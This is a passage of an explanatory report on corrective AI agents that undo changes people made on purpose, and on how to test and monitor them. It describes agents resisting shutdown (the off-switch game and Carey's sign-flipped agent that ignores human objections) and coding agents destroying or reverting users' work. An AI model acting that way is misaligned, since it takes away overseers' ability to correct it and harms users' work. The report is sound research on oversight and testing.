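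Many drivers used to switch off their lane systems. In an earlier survey, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found a lane system on in only 51% of the equipped cars it examined. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that the share had risen to 87% eight years later, based on nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington. The steering function was on in 76% of the vehicles, and only the warning was on in 11%.

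Newer cars more often warn with a vibration, which drivers find less annoying than a sound. They also tend to put the off switch in a menu instead of on a button. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (*Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, 2025) found more systems switched on where drivers had to use a menu, and the share switched on ranged from 56% to 99% between manufacturers. So the increase is only partly evidence that drivers like the systems, since some drivers may not have found the setting.

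When people can't easily tell an agent that a change is intended, they may disable the agent entirely, and then it corrects no faults either. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports 11% fewer relevant crashes among cars with lane departure warning. An IIHS researcher estimated that the reduction would have matched the larger effects found in earlier studies if drivers had left the warning on.

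### Inferring intent from behaviour

When a person has not signalled, an agent can try to infer what they want. *Predicting Driver Lane Change Maneuvers Using Vehicle Kinematic Data* (Chen, Gabler and Sherony) uses a car's motion to identify drivers who are changing lanes without signalling. It uses an adaptive threshold because normal lane-keeping differs between drivers and situations.

A person's behaviour can sometimes reveal an intention that the system's output cannot. A driver who turns the wheel steadily towards a free lane probably means to change lanes. The inference is risky because a driver who has lost consciousness may also push the wheel. IIHS researchers found that 34% of drivers in 631 lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated.

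Asking for confirmation reduces this risk when there is time to ask. Diabetes on the Net's *Use of a dual-hormone artificial pancreas during and after exercise* (2020) describes a system that detects exercise, asks the user to confirm it and then suspends insulin. The user no longer has to remember to announce exercise, and a false detection does not change the treatment by itself.

### The off-switch game

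People can also signal their intent after an agent has decided to act, for example by trying to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to let people stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the action would be.

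For a corrective agent, let the action be reversing a change, and let $U$ be the value of the reversal to the principal, with zero for leaving the change alone. If the principal would allow the reversal with probability $\pi(U)$, the advantage of waiting over the agent's best independent choice is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

In the earlier example, the detector's alarms indicate a fault 27% of the time. If reversing a fault is worth 5 and undoing a wanted change is worth −1, reversing at once is worth $0.27\times5 - 0.73\times1$, or about 0.61. A principal who can always tell faults from wanted changes would let the agent reverse only the faults, so waiting for the principal is worth $0.27\times5$, or about 1.34. The agent therefore gains 0.73 by waiting, although on balance reversing the change would be better than leaving it if the agent could not ask.

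Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. This requires the human's choice to depend on $U$. An agent that treats interventions as random events, like power cuts, learns nothing from them and has no reason to permit them.

The advantage shrinks if the principal makes mistakes. Suppose the principal gives the right answer with probability $q$, whether or not the change is a fault. In the example, waiting beats reversing at once only if $q$ exceeds about 0.65. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's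 choice depends on only five statistics.

Even a rational principal may know less than the agent about some things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant with code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations of versions are equally likely.

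| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running old code at once and asking only about new code, since the worst result of running old code is a loss of 1. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user would allow only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. A corrective agent should therefore include its evidence when it asks, because a principal who knows the plan may not know what the agent has detected.

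### Carey's objection

An agent in the off-switch game defers because of its beliefs, which may be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in the agent's account of what the human values. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the game.) One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty agent calculates the first action's value as 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the human tells it.

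The error has a 10% chance of occurring, so the disaster happens 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the expected value. No instructions from the human can then make the expected value positive. Adding an option to shut the agent down does not help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey.

The same thing happens with smaller errors. Suppose the agent in the earlier example believes that 99% of its alarms indicate faults, when the true figure is 27%, and correctly believes that the principal is right 90% of the time. If the principal objects to a reversal, the agent's odds of a fault fall from 99:1 to 11:1, which is still a 92% probability, so it reverses the change. With the correct starting figure, the objection would have lowered the probability to 4%, and the agent would have left the change alone.

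Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so they advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. The advice is good but only partly answers Carey's point that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake.

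*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent of this type shuts down when it should, including that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Puppet would not have met the second condition because it had no information about Reddit's migration.

Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that carries out a shutdown command whatever the rest of the agent calculates. In his example, the human can then choose the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. A faulty agent may still find a way to avoid situations in which people can shut it down. This matters less for an ordinary corrective agent, which can't redesign itself, and a stop command outside its control is an easy protection to add. Deference based on uncertainty can then handle the ordinary cases in which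 the agent's model is roughly right.

### Asking first or acting first

The original off-switch game assumes that asking costs nothing. In practice it interrupts somebody, and a fault can do damage before they answer. As before, let $p$ be the probability of a fault, $C_F$ the cost of leaving one in place and $C_W$ the cost of undoing a wanted change. Let $h$ be the cost of the interruption and $D$ the part of $C_F$ that a fault causes before the answer arrives. The expected loss from asking is

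$$h + p\,[qD + (1-q)C_F] + (1-p)(1-q)C_W.$$

The agent should ask when the loss from asking is lower than both $(1-p)C_W$, the loss from reversing the change at once, and $pC_F$, the loss from leaving it alone.

In the example, reversing at once has an expected loss of 0.73. If the principal is right 95% of the time and an interruption adds a loss of 0.1, asking is better as long as $D$ is below about 2.1, or 41% of the total harm a fault would do. If that harm built up evenly over an hour, the agent could wait about 25 minutes for an answer. If undoing a wanted change were as harmful as leaving a fault, asking would still be best until a fault had done 78% of its harm.

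A lane-keeping system can't ask before it acts, because a drifting car may leave the road within seconds and the driver may be asleep. Instead, it makes a small steering correction. Reddit's autoscaler could have asked when a third of the servers vanished from its register. Terminating them would be slow to undo, and an engineer could have confirmed within minutes that they were healthy. But for a single crashed server, asking would be more trouble than a needless replacement.

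The formula also shows why habitual approval is harmful. A principal who approves every proposal without reading it gives the agent no information, so asking has an expected loss $h + pD$ higher than reversing at once. Habitual approval may also lead everyone to believe that a person has checked the proposals. A designer can look for it by examining the refusal rate in the agent's records. If about 73% of the alarms concern changes that people wanted, an attentive principal should refuse about 73% of the proposed reversals, and a rate near zero means that the approvals are little evidence that the reversals are wanted. An agent that asks only when the answer could change its decision asks less often, which leaves people more time for each question.

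Principals will sometimes not answer, so the designer should decide in advance how long the agent waits and what it does if no answer comes. While waiting, the agent can often pause the change, as Azure's Aegis does with software releases.

### How well AI agents ask

AI agents can ask questions in ordinary language, but they do not yet reliably judge when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that language models instructed to seek clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with one reward for asking only when a query was ambiguous, and another for questions whose answers made the correct final answer more probable. Their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier method, which used a larger model. But these were question-answering tasks, where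 an unnecessary question does little harm and a wrong answer doesn't break anything.

Evidence from longer tasks is mixed. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from task instructions and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user who had the full instructions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that the models differed widely in how they used the tool. Simulated users like this one always have the answer, but real users may not. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which questions about software tasks users can answer.

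*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. When the goal of a task was unclear, clarification raised the estimated success rate by about 15 percentage points. It did little to reduce violations of constraints, which limit what an agent may do while pursuing its goal. This is discouraging for corrective agents, because "leave the autoscaler off" is a constraint, and an agent could break it even if it fully understood its goal.

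None of these tests measures whether agents ask before they undo somebody's change. The results suggest that a general instruction to ask when unsure would not be enough, because an agent is often confident when it is about to reverse a change by mistake. Puppet's configuration, for example, was clear. A designer can instead require the agent to ask before any reversal that is hard to undo, however confident it is. The question should identify the change and the proposed correction: "The autoscaler is off, but the configuration requires it to be on. Did someone stop it deliberately, and until when should it stay off?" The answer to the second part tells the agent how long to hold off on the correction.

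## Testing an agent on healthy systems and wanted changes

Before putting an agent in charge of a real system, a designer can check whether it leaves wanted changes alone. Most published tests of corrective agents can't be used for this because every case in them contains a fault.

Suppose a test consists of 100 faulty systems, and an agent scores a point for each fault it reports. A program that prints "fault" without examining anything scores 100. Adding another thousand faulty systems would not expose it, because the test would still include no healthy ones. Requiring agents to repair the faults doesn't solve the problem. If each fault comes from a recent change, an agent that undoes every recent change will do well.

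In *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that look after cloud software. One task was to say whether a system had a fault. On 13 systems that all had faults, a simplified version of an agent called Flash, rebuilt by the researchers, was right every time, and GPT-4 with access to a command line was right on nine. On two systems without faults, only GPT-4 was right. Flash and two other agents mistook normal activity, such as the test's own simulated traffic, for a fault.

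When the success rates on faulty and healthy systems are averaged, Flash scores 50%, the same as a program that always answers yes, and GPT-4 scores 85%. Two healthy systems are too few to rank agents, since an agent guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. But they are enough to show that a perfect score on faulty systems is not evidence that an agent can recognise a healthy one.

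### Four kinds of trial

The earlier formula split a deviation into a part the principals want ($w_t$), a part they don't want ($f_t$), and noise. Each of the first two can be present or absent, which gives four kinds of trial.

| Trial | Wanted change | Fault | Right response | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy system | No | No | Do nothing | Share of trials in which the agent reports a fault or acts |
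| Harmless deliberate change | Yes | No | Leave the change in place | Reversal rate, the share of trials in which the agent removes some of the wanted effect |
| Deliberate change with a harmful side effect | Yes | Yes | Remove the harm and keep the rest | Share of trials in which the harm is gone and the wanted effect remains |
| Real fault | No | Yes | Repair it | Share of faults repaired, and the time taken |

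A designer needs all four because simple, bad policies can pass some of them. The next table ignores the occasional false alarm.

| Policy | Healthy system | Harmless change | Harmful side effect | Real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Undo every deviation | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Undo deviations outside the control limits | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
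| The same, but accept anything labelled "planned" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Three of these four policies get full marks on a test made up only of real faults. If the team adds healthy systems, the test will catch the agent that responds to noise, but the team will still approve one that undoes every improvement large enough to detect. An agent that accepts anything labelled "planned" fails only when a planned change does harm, as one did at Cloudflare.

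### False reports on healthy networks

The largest test with healthy systems is *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), which contains 200 troubleshooting cases for eight emulated computer networks. Each case starts with a ticket, a message reporting a problem. In 80 cases the ticket accurately describes a real fault, and in 48 there is a fault but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the remaining 72 the network is healthy and the ticket is mistaken. One of these tickets reports that an office's connection drops out for a few seconds at random, when it is actually stable.

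Each of three agents attempted every case three times with the same 22 diagnostic tools. ReAct, a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, ran on GPT-5. Claude Code and SADE, which adds written playbooks for different families of faults, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have come out since, so the rates below may not hold for current ones.

The agents did better on real faults than on healthy networks. On real faults, they averaged 0.93 out of 1 when the ticket was accurate and at least 0.91 when it was misleading, since a real fault leaves evidence that contradicts a wrong explanation.

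| Agent | Runs with an answer | Reported a fault | Share of answers | Share of all runs that were wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 210 | 51 | 24% | 26% |
| ReAct | 209 | 33 | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Code | 198 | 21 | 11% | 18% |

Each agent had 216 runs, and the last column also counts those that ended without a usable answer. Claude Code had more of these than the other agents, and counting them removes nearly all of its lead over ReAct. A test should report both figures, because an agent that investigates a healthy network until it runs out of time has not recognised that the network is healthy.

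Tseng and colleagues found that the agents usually disproved the symptom reported in the ticket, but then kept probing until they found some harmless feature of the network that could serve as a cause. The agents had no criterion for deciding when they had looked enough. The playbooks may have made this worse by giving SADE more things to look for. SADE and Claude Code used the same model, but SADE reported faults on healthy networks more than twice as often and scored slightly lower on accurately reported faults (0.91 against 0.94).

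The wording of the ticket mattered even more. The researchers rewrote the 72 mistaken tickets in several styles without changing the networks. Across the three agents, 17% of answers reported a fault with the original tickets. The share was 16% when a non-technical reporter confidently named a cause, 35% when the same reporter sounded unsure, and 47% when the ticket also contained no addresses or device names to check. A vague complaint gives an agent no definite claim to test and refute. Claude Code was the most sensitive to wording. With the vaguest tickets, about half its runs ended without an answer and 74% of its answers reported a fault, so it correctly found the network healthy in only about one run in eight.

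These results concern false reports and diagnosis, not the reversal of intended changes. The test did not score agents on carrying out the repairs they proposed, and nobody deliberately changed the networks during a run. Some networks have intentional restrictions, such as limits on traffic between offices, and an agent that blamed one of these would be close to recommending a mistaken reversal. The published averages don't separate such cases from other false reports.

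Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents on 200 bugs that had already been fixed, so the system was healthy but the agent could still change it. They tried several instructions for reducing needless changes, and the best one told the agent to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or abstain if there was nothing to fix. Needless changes fell from 35% to about 20% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from about 40% to 12% with GPT-5.4 mini. Telling agents to reproduce the bug without mentioning that they could abstain did not help. Designers should therefore test an agent with the same instructions it will have in use.

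The better instruction also did no measurable harm on ordinary unfixed bugs, so a team that ran only those two kinds of trial would have adopted it. But the researchers also tested the agents on 150 bugs that someone had already tried and failed to fix. With the better instruction, the share of these that the agents wrongly left alone rose from 71% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini. A failed fix is a deliberate change that still needs correcting, and the agents seem to have taken it as a sign that the work was finished.

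### Comparing an agent with no agent

The natural comparison for an agent that runs a live system is a run in which nobody intervenes, as under rule 1 of the funnel experiment. SRE-Marathon, the test in which Tian and colleagues put AI agents in charge of online applications, includes such a run. An agent takes a turn every two minutes while about 60 faults arrive over an hour, and each fault clears by itself after four to twelve minutes. The researchers estimate how many user requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, then divide by the figure for a run with the same faults and no agent. A result above 100% means that users would have been better off without the agent.

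With the model Kimi K2.5, five of the nine methods based on language models did worse than doing nothing, at 103% to 151%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, only one did, at 100.8%. A fixed script that used no language model and rolled back a service whenever its error rate rose also did worse than doing nothing, at 111%. That script had the second-highest score in the test for handling faults, so nobody would have spotted this problem from the main score.

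These percentages are very noisy. Each averages three runs, one for each application, and the comparison uses a single recording without an agent. A method called ORBIT took no actions, so its true figure should be 100%, but it scored 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Another method, OpsMem, took only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5 and scored 124%. Either one of those actions did a lot of damage or the figures vary by far more than ORBIT's results suggest. OpsMem also had the best figure, 77% with GPT-5.6 Luna, without repairing any fault. The results are a good reason to include a no-action run, but they are weak evidence about any particular agent.

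They also do not show that mistaken reversals caused the harm. With Kimi K2.5, 47% of the 68 actions taken by the worst method, which retrieves recent measurements and asks a model for a plan, affected services with no active fault. But another method with the same planning prompt and almost the same share of such actions (46% of 69) scored 92%. Some of these actions may have come too late. If a fault clears before the agent responds, the agent is adjusting a healthy service, much as someone moves the funnel to correct a miss that will not recur.

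SRE-Marathon could not have measured whether agents undo harmless changes. Every code change it deploys contains a defect, so an agent that rolled back every new release would never undo a harmless one. Adding harmless releases to the schedule would fix this.

### Changes that users make on purpose

An agent can also leave a harmful change in place because a person made it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, designed SWE-Touch to measure this error. They had three models attempt each of 200 standard repair tasks to find out which parts of the code a repair has to deal with. A separate agent then wrote a plausible edit to that code, seven lines long on average.

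The researchers checked each edit against the task's tests, which had to fail with the edit alone, pass with a known correct repair, and fail with both together. The last condition ensures that the agent cannot succeed by ignoring the edit and making the usual repair. During a run, the edit appeared with a message from a simulated user when the agent reached the relevant code, up to three times.

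The average loss was 7.7 percentage points, but models differed widely. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Among the nine models, those that changed or removed the user's edit more often in their failed runs tended to lose less. Announcing the edit helped little. Of the four models also tested without a message, three did slightly worse with one. Agents still failed in 28% of the runs in which they acted against the edit.

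This design can reward an agent for reversing too much. In a sample of runs, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit 90% of the time, which was correct because every edit was harmful. An agent that deleted every user edit would look just as good. Tan and colleagues used harmless edits as a control, but this would not expose such an agent because they measured whether it completed the task, not whether the user's edit survived.

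OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closer to providing the missing measure. It scores coding agents on deliberately difficult cases where they must undo their own work in a workspace that the user has also been changing. "Perfect reversion" apparently means that the model undid all of its own work and none of the user's. A separate test measures whether models avoid destructive actions.

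| Model (scores out of 1) | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion | Destructive actions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

If the scores are shares of trials, GPT-5.5 lost some of the user's work in about 43% of these cases. OpenAI does not give the number of trials, so small differences may be due to chance. The cases also differ too much from SWE-Touch for a direct comparison. Still, someone who saw only GPT-5.5's SWE-Touch results would think it handled user edits very well.

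An agent that preserves one kind of wanted change may not preserve another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The model scored higher than its predecessor on avoiding destructive actions but even lower on preserving the user's work. This is probably because leaving unfamiliar edits alone is easier than working out, at the end of a long session, who made which changes. GPT-5.5 also has trouble with this. OpenAI found that in simulated continuations of its staff's coding sessions, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking did.

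Evidence on later models is more general. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. Neither result measures how often the models reversed changes that a user wanted.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a team wants to test an agent that manages a website's servers. The agent can restart, add and remove servers, and roll back new releases. The team builds a copy of the site with simulated visitors and plans 60 trials of each kind.

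In the healthy trials, the site runs normally. Half of the trials include a mistaken complaint, and some complaints are vague because vague tickets caused the most false reports in FaulT-Bench. The team counts how often the agent reports a fault or acts, and compares the number of failed requests with the number in runs without an agent. It should repeat the no-agent run at least ten times to learn how much the figures vary by chance.

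If the agent makes small, continuous adjustments, comparing the variance of the output with and without it is more useful than counting its actions, but this can take a lot of data. A gain of 1 doubles the variance of a stable process, and the difference exceeds two standard errors with about 40 readings with the agent and 40 without. A gain of 0.2 raises the variance by only 11%, so reaching the same threshold takes about 1,500 readings of each.

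The harmless changes should affect something the agent monitors. Otherwise the agent has nothing to reverse and will pass whatever its policy. Examples include moving servers to a new register, switching off a third of them overnight to save money, or releasing a version that uses more memory to run faster. Each change should have a matching trial in which a fault produces the same readings, such as the same servers disappearing from the register because they have crashed. The agent then can't pass both trials by recognising a familiar pattern, and has to use a change record or ask. If a trial offers neither, the agent can't tell the change from the fault, and the team should accept waiting as a correct response to the harmless change.

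The trials also have to last long enough to reveal infrequent or gradual corrections. Puppet ran every half hour, so a 15-minute trial of Reddit's migration would have had an even chance of ending before Puppet restarted the autoscaler. An agent with a gain of 0.1 removes a tenth of a wanted change in its first correction, but about two-thirds after ten. The team should therefore measure how much of the wanted effect remains after many corrections, and decide in advance how large a loss counts as a reversal, such as more than 10%.

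Suppose the agent reverses none of the 60 harmless changes. Its true reversal rate may still be above zero. If the rate is $u$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no reversals in $n$ trials is $(1-u)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 60$ the bound is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

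The practical effect of a reversal rate depends on how many changes the agent would notice. In the earlier example, people made 980 good changes, and 5% of them, or 49, might be meant to move the measurement. A reversal rate of 4.9% would undo two or three of those 49. That may be acceptable if people can easily restore a change, but not if a reversal could take the site down.

A rule that allows no reversals will also reject many good agents. An agent that reverses 1% of wanted changes has only a 55% chance of completing 60 trials without a reversal. Allowing one or two reversals makes the test fairer but requires more trials.

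| Reversals allowed | Trials for a 5% bound | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1% passes | Trials for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts, because the bound doesn't hold if the team adds trials whenever the agent fails and stops as soon as the agent passes. Cost is seldom a good reason to run too few trials. The 3,960 runs by Tseng and colleagues cost \$1,525, or about 39 cents each. At that rate, 299 similar trials would cost less than \$120, although trials on a full copy of a website would cost more.

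Repeating the same trial is a poor substitute for new ones. Suppose the team runs 12 different changes five times each, and the results of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 trials then contain about as much information as

$$\frac{60}{1+4\times0.5} = 20$$

independent ones, and the bound rises from 5% to 14%. The bound also covers only changes like those in the test. An agent that never reversed a planned server move might still reverse a change of permissions, and the rate of false alarms in live use depends on conditions that a test copy may not reproduce.

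In the trials with harmful side effects, the team introduces a useful change that also breaks something, such as a security update that makes one page fail. The team records whether the failures stopped and whether the update was still in place, and counts a success only if both are true. An agent that rolls back the update would stop the failures but score zero. With 60 trials, the margin of error on the success rate is at most about 13 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a good agent from a poor one but not to compare two similar agents.

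The real faults include the crashes that match the harmless changes and some half-finished repairs like those Gloaguen and colleagues used. The team records how many faults the agent repairs and how long it takes.

Averaging the four results into one score would hide the trade between them. Suppose agent A reverses 10% of the wanted changes it notices and repairs 95% of faults, while agent B reverses 1% and repairs 80%. In the earlier example there were 49 noticeable wanted changes and 20 faults. If leaving a fault costs five times as much as undoing a wanted change, A's errors cost

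$$0.10\times49 + 0.05\times20\times5 = 9.9,$$

compared with 20.5 for B. If the two errors cost the same, A's total is 5.9 and B's is 4.5. The agents are equally good when a missed fault costs about 1.5 times as much as a mistaken reversal, so the team has to estimate that ratio before it can choose between them.

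## Monitoring and limiting corrections in use

An agent that passes its tests will still encounter intended changes that the tests didn't cover, and may undo some of them. Once it is running, its operators need a way to find these mistaken reversals and limits on how much damage any one of them can do.

### Health checks at Meta

Meta checks every code and configuration change as engineers release it. Many changes go first to test machines that receive a copy of real traffic, then to a few live machines or one small region, and then to larger groups. After each step, a program called Service Health Checker waits a set time and then examines measurements such as crashes, memory use and error rates. If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems automatically restore the previous version, while some pause the release and call an engineer.

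A check can use a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%. But traffic rises and falls through the day, so a fixed limit tends to be too tight at busy times or too loose at quiet ones. KL and colleagues found that for gradual faults it works better to compare the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same period. Suppose $b_t$ is the background variation that affects every machine at time $t$. The changed machines then average $r + b_t + w + f$ plus noise, and the unchanged ones average $r + b_t$ plus noise. Subtracting gives

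$$D = w + f + \text{noise}.$$

The comparison cancels out the background, but it still measures the sum of the wanted effect $w$ and the fault $f$. If engineers release a version that uses more memory to run faster, the extra memory will show up just as a leak would. Somebody still has to tell the checker how much extra memory to expect.

The size of the groups matters too. If machines vary independently with standard deviation $s$, comparing $m$ changed machines with $M$ unchanged ones has a standard error of

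$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{M}}.$$

An effect has to reach about $0.95s$ to exceed three standard errors with 10 changed and 1,000 unchanged machines, but only $0.13s$ with 1,000 of each. A small early group therefore limits the damage from a bad change but reveals only large effects, and Meta lets teams skip some checks on the smallest groups for this reason. The comparison can also miss a fault completely if, for example, a change overloads a database that all the machines share, because both groups slow down together and $D$ stays near zero.

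### The cost of false alarms

According to KL and colleagues, the main drawback of running these checks was false positives. Some thresholds were so tight that ordinary fluctuations crossed them. Other checks ran on too few machines, or failed because of trouble in a different team's service. Each false alarm paused or reversed a release and lengthened the queue behind it. Engineers who saw many of them stopped investigating, and some asked to have the check deleted.

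Meta spent a year improving the checks. A daily process estimated how often each check was wrong and showed the result to the team that owned it. Before changing a check, the team could test the new version on 30 days of past measurements, including known incidents. Meta also improved the default checks, which mattered a great deal because most teams never changed them. Over the year, the false positive rate across all services fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was too low, by 0.5% according to the paper.

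This is a large improvement, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the rate is a share of failed checks or of harmless releases, so it can't replace the invented 5% false alarm rate in the earlier calculation. KL and colleagues also give no matching figure for missed faults. Loosening every threshold would also have reduced false positives, and a sample of failed checks doesn't include faults that passed. The replay tool gives some protection, since a team can use it to see whether a looser check would have missed a past incident.

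### When people make the same change again

To estimate how often a check is wrong, Meta needs to know which rollbacks were mistakes. One sign it uses is whether engineers try the same change again afterwards. This is probably the most useful label available for finding mistaken reversals, because it comes from what people do and doesn't require anyone to fill in a form. Using it requires distinguishing an identical change from a repaired one.

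| After the reversal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Someone makes the identical change again and it causes no trouble | The reversal was a mistake |
| Someone makes the identical change again and the check fails again | The change is faulty, or the agent has repeated its mistake |
| Someone makes a repaired version of the change | The change was wanted but contained a fault |
| Nobody tries again | The change was faulty, or its author gave up |

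The last row is a blind spot. Let $v$ be the share of reversals that are mistaken, and $a$ the probability that someone whose wanted change was reversed will try again. If nobody repeats a faulty change, the operator sees repeated changes after a share $va$ of reversals. With $v = 10\%$ and $a = 80\%$, that share is 8%. If people become discouraged and $a$ falls to 20%, it drops to 2%, so the agent seems to be making a quarter as many mistakes although it is making as many as before.

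At Meta, $a$ is probably high, since releasing changes is part of an engineer's job. Where $a$ may be low, operators can contact a random sample of the people who didn't try again. They can also have the agent leave a small random share of suspect changes in place and ask a person to judge them. This second method measures $v$ whether or not people try again, but it leaves real faults running for longer, so it suits only changes that could do little harm.

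### Newcomers to Wikipedia

Wikipedia depends on volunteers, who are free to leave. Its editors control quality largely by reverting articles to earlier versions. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether reverts were driving newcomers away.

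The researchers sampled about 100 new accounts from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who couldn't see the dates read each newcomer's first session of edits and judged whether the person was trying to help. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in that session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

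In a regression on 1,708 well-meaning newcomers from the whole period, being reverted was associated with 39% lower odds of staying (95% interval 15 to 57%), after allowing for the year, the number of edits and some other factors. The odds were about a further 88% lower if the revert came from a bot (a program that edits automatically) or a semi-automated tool, but this estimate is very imprecise (interval 3 to 99%).

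These are correlations, and newcomers whose edits were reverted may have been less skilled or less committed. The half-year samples are also small, and 18.2% is only about 14 people. More importantly, the rise in first-session reverts is too small to explain most of the fall in retention. Even if every such revert had driven the newcomer away, an increase from 6.1% to 18.2% would have lowered retention only from 25.6% to about 22.3%. Deleted articles, later reverts and a growing body of rules may explain some of the rest.

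Many of the reverts were also reasonable, since someone trying to help can still make an article worse. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl studied 400,000 revisions in an earlier paper, presented at the *7th International Symposium on Wikis and Open Collaboration*, and found that reverts strongly discourage editors but on balance lead to more good work than they lose. Reverts did the most damage when much more experienced editors reverted newcomers. A count of repeated edits is also most likely to miss these newcomers.

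The share of corrections that are undone also depends on whose objections count. *Baseline*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the organisation behind Wikipedia, reports that other experienced editors undid about 3 to 5% of the reverts experienced editors made in 2022. Including new users, anonymous users and the person whose edit had been reverted raises the figure to 8 to 10%. The narrower count leaves out vandals who restore their own vandalism, but it also leaves out newcomers with a fair complaint, and neither count includes people who disagreed with a revert but said nothing.

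For bots, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* uses a similar measure, the share of reverts that someone other than the original author later undoes. In early 2026 it was 6.2% on the Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7% on the Romanian one. The gap means little, because other figures in the analysis imply that the Simple English bot made only about 32 reverts in the week studied, so two undone reverts would account for the 6.2%.

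### Do bots fight each other?

Unlike a discouraged newcomer, who leaves, a program will repeat its edit however often another program removes it. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, compared with 3 for human editors. The researchers concluded that bots designed to work together can end up in continuous disagreement. They also noted that bots make far more edits than people, and that a smaller share of those edits are reverts. Most of the disagreement involved links between language editions. They believed the conflict had ended because a central database took over those links in 2013.

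In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed that there had been much conflict. In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. It was removing links that the new database had made unnecessary, and its operator had obtained permission. Other reverts followed from human decisions. When editors rename an article and later restore the old name, the bots that keep links up to date have to undo each other's work.

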